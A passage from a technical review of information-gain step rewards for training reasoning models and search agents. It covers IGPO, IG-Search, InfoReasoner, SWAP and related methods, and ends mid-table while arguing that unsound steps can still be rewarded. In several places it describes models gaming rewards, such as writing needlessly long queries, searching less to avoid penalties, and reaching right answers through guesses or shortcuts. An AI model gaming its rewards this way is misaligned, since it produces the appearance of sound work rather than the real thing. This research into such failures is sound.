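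If the baseline is the question alone, a rationale that says only "the answer is 64" would have a very high likelihood gain. It would score low only if the baseline already included the information in such a restatement of the answer.

### A separate model that scores each step

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, use information gain to find the step where a trace goes wrong. Let $X_j$ be the question and everything the model has written up to step $j$, and $Y$ the correct answer. The information gain of step $j$ is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the new text, which equals the average likelihood gain:

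$$I(Y; X_j \mid X_{j-1}) = \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_j)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_{j-1})] \geq 0$$

With the true probabilities, this average can't be negative, because more text never makes an ideal predictor worse on average. A single trace can still have a negative gain, as in step 2 of the coat example.

Their main theorem is that if a solution needs a step the model can't carry out with any combination of operations it has learned, nothing the model writes from that step onwards adds information about the correct answer. This relies on the strong assumption that a trace carries no further information about the correct path once it has left that path. Arithmetic errors often violate it. In one of their examples, the model writes 153,770 for 3 × 51,290, which is wrong in one digit but still gives a lot of information about the final sum.

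To estimate the gains, Ton and colleagues fine-tune a separate supervisor model to predict the correct answer from unfinished reasoning. A four-step trace supplies five training examples, which pair the correct answer with the question alone, the question and the first step, and so on through all four steps. They then use the supervisor to score new traces, averaging the gain over the answer's tokens. In most of the experiments, the supervisor was GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

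They compared this method with two others that also learn from final answers. An outcome reward model is a classifier that predicts from a partial trace whether the final answer will be correct. Math-Shepherd scores each partial trace by the share of sampled completions that reach the correct answer. Both can fail when the outcome is predictable before the mistake happens.

In a simulation with five operations on lists of numbers, one model made a mistake at step 3 whenever a certain number in the result of step 2 was above 150. The outcome model lowered its prediction when that number appeared at step 2, one step too early. Math-Shepherd's completions repeated the mistake every time, so its score was zero from the beginning. The information gain stayed positive until step 3, when it fell below zero.

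Three other experiments used language models' reasoning:

- **Arithmetic.** Llama-3-8B calculated 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y for numbers up to 100,000. It was right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time. The supervisor was also a Llama-3-8B.
- **Altered GSM8K solutions.** GPT-4 rewrote solutions so that every multiplication was wrong. All traces with wrong final answers contained both multiplication and subtraction, and traces with correct answers contained neither.
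- **PRM800K.** People had marked the steps of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems as correct, wrong or neutral.

| Experiment | Step | Information gain per answer token | Outcome model's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3x | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| | 2y | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | 3x + 2y | 0.027 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | Addition | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| | Division | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| | Subtraction | 1.06 | 0.013 |
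| | Multiplication (always wrong) | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| PRM800K | Correct | 0.168 | 0.744 |
| | Wrong | 0.058 | 0.734 |
| | Neutral | −0.011 | 0.745 |

In the arithmetic test, the outcome model could predict success from x and y, so its score never changed. On GSM8K, it attributed errors caused by multiplication to subtraction. Information gain identified the faulty operation in both tests. The arithmetic result has another possible explanation, though. Once the trace contains 3x and 2y, a fine-tuned supervisor may be able to compute their sum, so even a correct third step would provide little new information. The high gain for subtraction also fits poorly with the theorem. In the three published examples, the subtraction follows a wrong multiplication, and the theorem predicts no gain there.

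Wrong steps in PRM800K had a positive average gain, higher than that of neutral steps, so an informative step isn't necessarily a valid one. Classifying individual steps was also harder than comparing averages:

| Experiment | Method | Accuracy | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (step 3) | Information gain | 96% | 98% | 6% |
| | Outcome model | 77% | 98% | 54% |
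| | Math-Shepherd | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Information gain | 72% | 95% | 62% |
| | Outcome model | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| PRM800K | Information gain | 74% | 84% | 37% |
| | Outcome model | 69% | 55% | 18% |

The lead over the outcome model shrinks from 19 points in the simulation to 5 on PRM800K, the only one of these three tests with naturally occurring mistakes. Ton and colleagues designed the simulation and the GSM8K data to expose the weakness of outcome labels. They also used the model under test to complete Math-Shepherd's traces, and a stronger model might have avoided Math-Shepherd's mistakes. They didn't test Math-Shepherd on PRM800K because the GPT-4 model that generated the dataset's solutions isn't public. They chose each method's cutoff between right and wrong steps on separate labelled data, so classifying steps still took some labels, although training the supervisor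 did not.

Information gain has a more general link to accuracy. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) proves a theorem that gives a minimum error rate based on the sum of the information each step's internal representation provides about the correct answer. With ten equally likely answers, the initial uncertainty is 2.30 nats. If the steps provide a total of 1 nat, the model must be wrong at least 31% of the time. The theorem doesn't give a maximum error rate, so a large total doesn't guarantee that the model will be accurate.

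### Measurements on reasoning models

*Think or Not?* (2025) applies step-level measures to two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. It treats each paragraph as a step and adds an answer prompt after it. For multiple-choice questions, the next-token probabilities then give the distribution over the options. For mathematics, a search finds the five most probable answers. The paper calls entropy reduction "information gain" and defines a separate "targeted" gain for the correct answer. The published formula for the targeted gain inverts its fraction, so the gain is negative when the correct answer's probability rises.

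In traces that ended correctly, entropy fell and the probability of the correct answer rose. These traces already had lower entropy and a more probable correct answer before the first step, especially on knowledge questions. On CommonsenseQA, most of the fall in entropy came early. On a set of true-or-false logic puzzles, entropy rose and then fell.

The paper uses these results to stop reasoning once entropy is low enough. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, QwQ-32B's average trace shrank from 14,596 tokens to 4,634, while accuracy went from 70.7% to 71.3%. With 30 problems and five attempts at each, that difference is one correct answer out of 150, so the benefit is the shorter trace. A looser threshold stopped reasoning too early, and accuracy on the logic puzzles fell from 99.96% to 71.6%.

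On arithmetic problems, smaller models are less likely to produce the correct answer early in their reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters after each step on 200 GSM8K problems. Of the problems they eventually solved, they could answer only 3.5% correctly after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually with further steps. When given a finished solution, however, the models relied more on its stated answer than on its reasoning. A large information gain for a step that states the answer may therefore reflect little more than the model copying that answer.

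Other studies measure when a model settles on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts a reasoning model's trace after each sentence and checks whether the model already gives the answer it gives after the full trace, whether or not that answer is correct. The study excludes questions the model can answer correctly without reasoning and traces that raise its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, so its results describe only traces that made a large difference. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measures the probability of the correct answer at the end of each step without adding an answer prompt. It uses the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state directly into token probabilities.

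### Stopping to answer or continuing to reason

Scoring the answer after each step takes much less compute than sampling completions. *STEP* (2026), which tracks the probability of a model's own final choice on multiple-choice questions, needs one forward pass per step and generates no extra text. Suppose a trace has 20 steps of 200 tokens each. Scoring a short reference answer after the question and after every step means reading about 42,000 tokens of reasoning, or only 4,000 if the software stores its intermediate results. Sampling 128 completions from the question and from each of the first 19 steps means generating about 5.4 million tokens, and even ten completions from each point would take 420,000. However, sampling directly estimates how likely the model is to succeed if it continues.

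In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a correct completion, which they call the potential, from 128 completions per cut on problems from the 2024 AIME. They prove that, averaged over traces that end correctly, the potential never falls as the trace gets longer. But it rose steadily in only 15% of individual correct traces for Qwen3-0.6B and 36% for Qwen3-32B, and it dropped sharply at some point in 41% and 18%, respectively.

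The potential would probably score step 2 of the coat example more fairly, because the model could continue to step 3 before answering. But it can also give useful steps no credit. If a model always carries out a necessary multiplication correctly, the potential is the same before and after it. In one trace, the potential rose little while Qwen2.5-1.5B set up and solved most of a difficult problem, then rose much more when the model substituted a number into an equation, where it often made mistakes. A correct step can also lower the potential. Qwen2.5-7B tried a valid inequality that gave too weak a bound, and most continuations from there did worse.

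Some progress carries over from one model to another. When Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the first 20% of a stronger model's trace, the weaker models began to solve problems they had failed. Qwen3-0.6B improved with partial traces from both Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different family with a different style of reasoning.

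## Training search agents and step-by-step reasoners on information gain

Measuring a step's gain takes little enough compute to be practical during training, so the gain can also serve as a reward. Most of this work concerns search agents, which are language models that answer a question by writing a search query, reading the results and searching again if necessary.

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with five failed attempts to name the director of the 1994 Oscar winner for best film. One attempt finds a page that names the correct director, Robert Zemeckis, but answers with the film's producer. Another searches for "best picture movies" and finds nothing useful. All five get an outcome reward of zero, so with a group baseline the model learns nothing from them. A reward for each search can distinguish the useful search from the useless one. The share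 of questions on which every attempt failed fell from about 58% at the start of the paper's training run to 10% at the end.

### Rewarding each search turn

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), treat a search turn as one step. It consists of some reasoning, a query and the results. Its reward is the likelihood gain, averaged over the $L$ tokens of the reference answer:

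$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_{\leq t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_{\leq t-1})\right]$$

Here $z_{\leq t}$ is the trace up to the end of turn $t$. The policy also computes the scores. One forward pass can score every turn, because the program appends a copy of the reference answer for each turn and prevents each copy from attending to later turns.

The last turn, in which the model answers, gets an outcome reward instead. This is the F1 score, which measures the answer's word overlap with the reference, or a penalty if the format is wrong. IGPO standardizes the gains and the outcome rewards separately within each group, then credits each turn with its own reward plus the discounted rewards of all later turns. An early search that only makes a later one possible therefore gets some of the later one's credit.

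Standardizing subtracts the group's average gain from every turn's gain. If the average is 0.5 nats, an extra search that gains 0.2 nats lowers the trace's total, even though it made the answer more likely. If the average is negative, an extra search that gains nothing raises the total.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and report higher accuracy than with outcome rewards alone. *A²TGPO* (2026) keeps their turn reward but adapts the limit on the size of each turn's update. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) also rewards search turns, using reward shaping. In classic shaping, the bonuses for each step cancel out over a complete trace, so they speed up learning without changing which policy is best. IGPO's gains don't cancel, and they add the final reference likelihood to what the policy is trained to maximize.

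### Random documents or an empty context

A turn's gain combines the effect of the documents with the effect of the reasoning around them. IG-Search tries to isolate the documents by asking how likely the answer would be if the same search had returned something irrelevant:

$$r_t = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid C_t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid C_t^{(j)})$$

Both log-probabilities are averaged over the answer's tokens and computed with the same policy that wrote the trace. $C_t$ is the trace up to search $t$, including the retrieved documents and the policy's summary of them. In each of the $N = 3$ alternatives $C_t^{(j)}$, the documents and summary come from a search for a different question.

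The two formulas can give quite different rewards. Liang and colleagues work through the question "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?", whose answer is Maximilian Wundt.

| Search | Log-probability with random documents | With the real documents | IG-Search reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "father of modern experimental psychology" | −3.59 | −2.07 | 1.52 |
| 2. "Wilhelm Wundt father" | −1.15 | −0.41 | 0.74 |

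IGPO's formula would give the second search 1.66 nats, the rise from −2.07 to −0.41. But 0.92 nats of that rise occur even with random documents, probably because the new thought and query already point to the Wundt family. IG-Search rewards only the remaining 0.74 nats.

Liang and colleagues made other comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven question-answering tests.

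| What replaces the real documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random documents and their summary | 43.0 |
| Random documents, with the original summary | 42.8 |
| The lowest-ranked results for the same query | 41.4 |
| Nothing | 40.3 |
| No step reward | 40.3 |

The step reward added nothing when the comparison was an empty context. Liang and colleagues say this is because removing the documents also changes the length of the text and the position of everything after them, which affects the probabilities regardless of what the documents say. The lowest-ranked results are also a poor comparison, because they are still partly relevant. This evidence favors random documents, although the researchers probably tuned the method's other settings with them, which would put the empty context at a disadvantage.

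Comparing against random documents can still give a misleading reward when the model can already answer the question. For "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?", a relevant page contains both 1887 and 1889. The model assigns 1889 a slightly lower probability after reading this page than after reading irrelevant ones, so a good query gets a reward of −0.24.

*InfoPO* (2026) trains agents that interact with users. It measures how much the feedback from a turn changes the agent's next action, compared with when that feedback is hidden. This measure doesn't require a reference answer, but misleading feedback can change the next action as much as useful feedback can. InfoPO combines the measure with an outcome reward and gives it more weight when the outcomes in a group barely vary.

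### Keeping the agent searching

IG-Search gives the step reward only to the tokens of the search query, since the query determines which documents are retrieved. For a query of $n$ tokens, it adds 0.3 times the reward, divided by $n$, to each token's ordinary advantage. The search that found Robert Zemeckis had a reward of 1.58, so the tokens of its query share a total of 0.47, however many there are. Without the division, the model learned to write needlessly long queries, and accuracy fell to 40.8%. Applying the reward to every token in the trace gave an accuracy of 41.3%.

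The method also adjusts the rewards before using them. Values between −0.5 and 0.5 become zero, which removes cases like the Eiffel Tower. Values above 3 are compressed, and negative values shrink to a tenth of their size. The last adjustment matters most because, with full-strength penalties, the model learned to avoid bad searches by searching less. Searches per question fell towards 1, compared with about 1.85 under the weaker penalty, and accuracy dropped to 39.1%.

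The outcome reward comes from AutoRefine, an earlier search agent, and combines the F1 score of the final answer with a bonus if the summaries contain the reference answer. Adding the step reward to AutoRefine improved accuracy by 3.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.5 at 3 billion, 2.1 at 7 billion and 2.3 at 14 billion, and made each training step only 6.4% slower. The improvement at 3 billion parameters held up over three training runs.

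It's less clear that the method needs probabilities. Much of the reward seems to come from finding a page that contains the answer, and the ablations don't include a simple bonus for each search that finds one. GiGPO, another step-level method, compares actions that different traces took in the same situation and doesn't use reference likelihood. Its average was 42.1%, 0.9 points behind IG-Search, but this depended on a very high score on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. IG-Search was ahead on the other six tests.

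Liang and colleagues also compare IG-Search with IGPO's published results for a 3-billion-parameter model. IG-Search averages an F1 score of 51.8, against 48.9 for IGPO. Nearly all of this lead comes from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the two datasets IG-Search was trained on. The systems also used different search engines, so the comparison doesn't show which reward is better.

### Grouping answers by meaning

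A reward based on one reference string treats "Bolton" and "Bolton, England" differently, though they may be the same answer. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, address this with InfoReasoner. For each search, the policy samples 12 answers from the question alone and 12 from the question with the retrieved documents. A second model compares the answers in pairs and clusters those that imply each other. A cluster's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its answers.

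Hu and colleagues' theory defines information gain as the fall in entropy over these clusters. However, they point out that this could reward a search that makes the model confidently wrong, so they train on the likelihood gain of the correct cluster, $c^*$, instead:

$$r_t = \log p(c^* \mid x, e_t) - \log p(c^* \mid x)$$

$e_t$ stands for the documents from search $t$. In one example, the question is whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. A search that returned a song called "Instinct" got a reward of −0.915.

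If none of the 12 sampled answers is correct, the correct cluster is empty and its log-probability is undefined. The published algorithm doesn't specify a value for this case. Ordinary reference likelihood is defined even when the model would almost never produce the reference answer. Sampling and clustering also make training take 1.9 times as long.

InfoReasoner scores each search, averages the scores, multiplies the average by 0.6 and adds 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference. Every token in the trace gets the same advantage, so the policy doesn't learn which search earned the reward. The published algorithm also scores each set of documents on its own, so it can't reward a pair of documents that are useful only together. Hu and colleagues found such a pair for a question about where the band behind an album formed. One document named the band and the other named the city,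 and the gain from both was larger than the sum of their separate gains.

On the same seven tests, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 34.6%, compared with 29.9% without the gain term. But the score varied irregularly with the weight of that term, and the other weights tested, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, gave 32.7%, 31.5%, 30.4% and 32.0%. The average over all five weights is 32.2%, so a typical improvement is closer to 2.3 points than 4.7. Baselines are also hard to compare between papers, since the 3-billion-parameter AutoRefine base model scores 21.7% here and 40.5% in Liang and colleagues' paper.

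### Using the gain without rewarding it

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gain mainly to decide which searches to continue. The attempts at a question form a tree, and the program is more likely to extend branches that have made the reference answer more probable. Completed attempts still get a right-or-wrong reward, so a misleading gain mostly wastes computation instead of directly rewarding a bad search. Average accuracy was 2.9 points above the strongest baseline at 3 billion parameters and 1.8 points above it at 7 billion. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) applies information gain to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

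Zhang and colleagues chose this approach partly because successful traces had much larger gains than failed ones. *CIGPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in 3,972 traces. The total gain averaged 4.06 for correct answers and 2.10 for wrong ones, but the paper warns that easier questions might explain the difference. Badly formatted answers averaged 2.97, partly because their traces had more turns. Their gain per turn was about 1.5, compared with 1.6 for wrong answers and 2.7 for correct ones.

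### Comparing a solution with a reference chain

Documents can give a search agent new facts, whereas a gain in written reasoning comes only from useful computation.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, reward a segment of reasoning for making a good continuation more likely, instead of the answer itself. The policy first writes several solutions with the reference answer in view. The program keeps the one after which the reference answer is most probable and uses it as the reference chain. It then cuts each ordinary trace into equal segments and scores the trace up to segment $i$:

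$$r_i = \max_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, z_{\leq i}) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, \text{masked } z_{\leq i})\right]$$

$s_t$ is the reference chain from step $t$ onwards, and the comparison omits the trace so far. The final segment's score is the log-probability of the reference answer.

This could solve a problem in the coat example, where the correct step "The first cut takes off 20 dollars" made "64" less likely. If the reference chain continues with "That leaves 80", the same step should make that continuation more likely and earn a positive score. However, the reward depends on the quality of the reference chain. When Zhong and colleagues chose the chain at random instead of by likelihood, accuracy was lower than when they trained without the step reward.

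P2S still needs an outcome checker, because it uses the segment scores only when every well-formatted attempt at a question fails. It then combines them into one score for the whole trace. The outcome-only baseline rewards word overlap with the reference. On DROP, a test of reading and simple calculation, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 70.7% with P2S and 68.4% without the segment scores. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% with P2S and 74.4% with outcome rewards. Each score is an average of verdicts from three language-model judges.

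On medical questions the improvement was smaller. P2S scored 24.3%, compared with 22.9% for RLPR and 21.8% for the starting model, and one of the three judges rated P2S below both. The ablations also look noisy. P2S gives later segments more weight, but if segments are numbered from 1, the weights range only from 0.73 to 1, so the result is close to a plain average. Yet switching to a plain average lowered the score by 2.7 points, more than removing the segment scores did.

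### Credit for beating the best earlier score

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use step gains to shorten reasoning. Their method, SWAP, rewards a step only if it raises the reference answer's log-probability above its highest earlier value:

$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the policy's log-probability per answer token after step $k$, and $\ell_0$ is the value before any reasoning. This prevents a trace from earning credit repeatedly by lowering the answer's likelihood and then raising it again.

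SWAP also penalizes a correct trace that is longer than the median correct trace for the same question. It divides the penalty among the steps in proportion to $\exp(-g_k/\tau)$, where $g_k$ is the ordinary gain and $\tau$ controls how unequal the shares are. The table applies both rules, with $\tau = 1$, to the coat example, where the probability of "64" starts at 0.10.

| Step | Probability afterwards | Ordinary gain | SWAP credit | Share of the length penalty |
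|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two cuts, one after the other | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 21% |
| 2. The first takes off 20 dollars | 0.05 | −0.88 | 0 | 60% |
| 3. That leaves 80, so the second takes off 16 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 1.61 | 2% |
| 4. 80 − 16 = 64 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 17% |

The credit rule no longer punishes step 2, and step 3 gets credit only for the rise from 0.12 to 0.60. But the penalty still uses the ordinary gain, so step 2 receives most of the penalty even though it is correct and necessary. This happens less often within a short calculation, because SWAP's steps are about 350 tokens long and a single step would contain all four sentences. Using 150-token steps lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.5% to 83.6%.

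The step credits add up to the highest log-probability the reference answer reaches during the trace, minus its starting log-probability. If the answer's probability rose to 0.90 and then fell to 0.05, the trace would keep all of its credit as long as it still ended with the right answer. SWAP ignores the step rewards when the final answer is wrong, so it needs a way to check that answer.

Li and colleagues trained distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on five sets of math problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, while its average response shrank from 9,775 tokens to 3,486. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.2% to 66.8% while using about half as many tokens. The best earlier method for shortening reasoning scored 66.7% at that size, with somewhat longer responses.

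Ablations with the smaller model tested the two uses of step gains separately. An outcome reward with a length penalty gave 48.6% accuracy. Adding credit for progress and dividing the penalty evenly between steps raised this to 53.4%, with 4,676 tokens. Dividing the penalty according to the gains instead left accuracy unchanged but reduced token use by another quarter. Training on the step rewards alone gave 45.4%, below the starting model.

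### Credit for each token

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) assigns credit to individual tokens and trains without an outcome checker. The main reward for a reasoning trace is the total log-probability of the reference answer given that trace. The method evaluates each reasoning token by comparing its probability with and without the reference answer in the prompt.

This looks like the reverse of likelihood gain, but in theory the two are equal. For a token $u_t$, Bayes' rule gives

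$$\log \frac{p(u_t \mid x, y^*, u_{<t})}{p(u_t \mid x, u_{<t})} = \log \frac{p(y^* \mid x, u_{\leq t})}{p(y^* \mid x, u_{<t})}$$

The right-hand side is the token's likelihood gain. Computing it directly requires scoring the answer after every token, while the left-hand side needs only two passes, one with the answer in the prompt and one without. In GeneralThinker, however, the two probabilities on the left come from different models, the current policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, so the equality is only approximate.

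Piao and Park standardize the token scores within each trace, cap extreme values and keep the scores from reversing the sign of the trace's advantage. With their chosen setting, a token's advantage differs from the trace's by at most 10%. Training became unstable without these limits, although fewer than 5% of tokens reached the cap.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the main comparison, which appears to use the smallest model, the token scores raised the average on mathematics and science from 31.5% to 34.0%. More than half of this gain comes from AMC23, where the model solved 12 of 40 problems instead of 8. On general-knowledge tests, the average rose only from 36.4% to 37.0%. Replacing the right-or-wrong reward with the likelihood reward had already added 1.8 points there.

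### Where step rewards help

The next table compares each method with training without its step term. The last column shows the worst published variant that kept a step term.

| Method | Outcome checker in training | Test | Without the step term | Full method | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-Search (3B) | Yes | Seven search tests | 40.3 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
| InfoReasoner (3B) | Yes | Seven search tests | 29.9 | 34.6 | 30.4 |
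| P2S (1.5B) | Yes | DROP | 68.4 | 70.7 | 66.2 |
| SWAP (1.5B) | Yes | Five mathematics tests | 48.6 | 53.4 | 45.4 |
| GeneralThinker (probably 1.5B) | No | General knowledge | 36.4 | 37.0 | 34.3 |

Four of the five worst variants did worse than using no step rewards. The signal is useful, but it is noisy enough that how a method applies it can matter more than whether the method uses it.

The benefit is clearest for questions that take several searches. In IG-Search's ablation, the step reward added an average of 3.3 points on the four tests of such questions and 1.9 points on the three where one search is usually enough. InfoReasoner's gain was about 4.6 points on both kinds of question, which makes sense for a method whose reward doesn't identify which search was useful.

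## The case against: a step can predict the answer without being sound

The main objection to these rewards is that a step can make the reference answer more likely without being sound, or be sound without making the answer more likely. A likelihood gain measures how much easier the reference answer has become for one model to predict. Soundness does not depend on the model, because a step is sound if it is true and follows from what came before. Better clipping or weighting might remove much of the noise in step rewards, but the objection would still apply.

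### Four counterexamples

| Case | Question | Text of the trace | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false step that leads to the right answer | Simplify 16/64. | "Cross out the 6 on the top and the bottom." | "1/4" becomes likely |
| Two errors that cancel | What is the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 4? | "Area is base times height. 6 × 4 = 12." | "12" becomes likely |
| A bare guess | What does the 100-dollar coat cost after two cuts of 20%? | "It's probably 64." | "64" becomes likely |
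| A true and necessary step with no effect | Is exactly one of 391 and 397 prime? | "391 = 17 × 23, so it isn't prime." | "Yes" stays at 50% |

Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but crossing out the 4s in 14/42 gives 1/2 when the answer is 1/3. A model rewarded for crossing out shared digits learns a rule that usually fails.

In the triangle example, the first error is leaving out the factor of one half and the second is a multiplication mistake. Suppose the probability of "12" starts at 0.50, falls to 0.10 after the wrong formula and rises to 0.90 after the wrong product. The gains are −1.61 and 2.20 nats, so the second error gets the highest score in the trace. If the guess about the coat raises the probability of "64" from 0.10 to 0.90, it also gains 2.20 nats, as much as the complete four-step solution.

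The prime-number step gains nothing because the answer still depends entirely on 397. Steps like this also occur in real reasoning. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) measured gains in human-written chains of deductions about science. Only 72.7% of the chains had a positive gain at every step, though 92% did when three consecutive steps counted as one.

Step scores based on sampled completions have similar problems. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) treats a partial solution as correct if any completion reaches the right answer, and ignores false positives. *GenPRM* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a correct step scores poorly because the model fails to finish a hard problem from it. Both approaches infer a step's quality from the outcome, which *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical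 Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes from judging the step directly.

### What subtracting a baseline leaves out

Subtracting the no-reasoning baseline removes whatever the model could predict from the question alone. But adding a trace changes several things at once, including the text's length, format, vocabulary and argument, so the difference doesn't show which of them raised the likelihood.

A model that has learned to write a block of reasoning before every answer may do badly when it has to answer without one. Suppose it gives the reference answer, "64", a probability of 0.10 with no trace, 0.70 after a block of meaningless dots and 0.72 after a real solution. The solution's likelihood gain is 1.97 nats, but 1.95 of those come from having a block at all rather than from the reasoning in it.

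A better test changes the argument and keeps everything else fixed. If an experimenter changes "That leaves 80" to "That leaves 90" and removes the later steps, a model that relies on the sentence should shift from 64 towards 72. This shows only that the model uses the trace, not that the trace is sound. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates correctness from faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. If a model reaches its answer by crossing out the sixes and writes that step down, its reasoning is faithful even though the method is bad.

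Rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried such a reward on models that choose between acting and abstaining, and found no measurable improvement in faithfulness over the untrained model. Its proposed explanation is that the reward mostly measured whether a reasoning block was present, regardless of its content. Runs with the same accuracy reward also differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did, so a single run would not have been enough to show a benefit.

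### Right answers from unsound methods

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied how often models reach correct answers through shortcuts, such as guessing a formula or checking only that a remembered answer fits. They found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The share of correct answers reached through shortcuts ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across leading models.

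These rates come from a panel of language models that agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions and caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed. The definition of a shortcut also includes some sound reasoning. In one example, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimates their size, tests nearby numbers and finds six that multiply to that product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But the final multiplication proves the answer, because a number has only one factorization into primes.

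Relevant, coherent reasoning can also lead to the right answer despite an invalid step. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) found that flawed solutions to grade-school problems were more than twice as likely to reach the right answer if all their steps were relevant and coherent. A likelihood reward would therefore tend to favour the relevant, coherent solutions despite their flaws.

Models trained to score solutions may also give too much weight to coherence. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the scoring model's input. When a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics tests fell only from 66.5% to 66.1%. Changing the numbers in the question affected the scores much more. They conclude that the scores reflect whether the text is consistent, not whether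 the reasoning solves the problem. However, a full solution usually repeats the important numbers, so a scorer might be able to judge it without the question.

Neither study tests training on reference likelihood. Ren and colleagues evaluated finished solutions, and Xu and colleagues studied scorers that work without a reference answer. A coherent solution to the wrong problem would normally score badly if the scorer had a reference answer.

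### What happens during training

Studies of training with answer checkers provide more relevant evidence. Zhou and colleagues showed that VeriFree has the same objective as an exact-match checker when only one answer string is correct, so the two rewards should share some weaknesses.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 types of puzzle with checkable answers. They cut off its reasoning traces at each token and measured how far the probability of its final answer was from the probability after the full trace. This score is near zero when the answer is already settled at the start. Training lowered the score on 19 of the 40 types.

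The model may not have needed to reason on many of these tasks. Where the written reasoning had little influence on the model's answer and gave a second model little basis for one, the model was about 5 points less accurate on average than a version trained to answer immediately. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

When Yu and colleagues then added their measure of influence to the reward, the measure rose and accuracy stayed about the same. But a trace of filler that ends in a guess would also score well on this measure, because the answer becomes likely only at the end. Combining rewards can also fail, as in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), where a 14-billion-parameter model's correctness stopped improving when a faithfulness reward was added to the correctness reward.

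Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* that training on final answers can make reasoning less faithful to a source text. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer questions about passages. After training, the passages supported more of its answers, but more of its reasoning traces contained unsupported statements. Such statements can cause later mistakes. When GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on these statements, the untrained model answered 59% of them unfaithfully. This rate is high partly because the test kept only the hardest of five candidate questions each time.

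The best reply is a theorem from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let $s$ be the share of sampled traces that are sound, $\alpha$ the average reward after a sound trace and $\beta$ the average after an unsound one. With a large group, the average advantage of a sound trace is

$$\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

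where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha > \beta$, so training favours sound reasoning if it leads to the right answer more often. The proof uses only averages, so it also works when the reward is a likelihood.

However, a positive average doesn't mean that every unsound trace loses. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of trace:

| Trace | Share | Reference likelihood | Reward minus average |
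|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 0.80 | +0.41 |
| Unsound, leads to another answer | 60% | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| Guess of the right answer | 10% | 0.90 | +0.51 |

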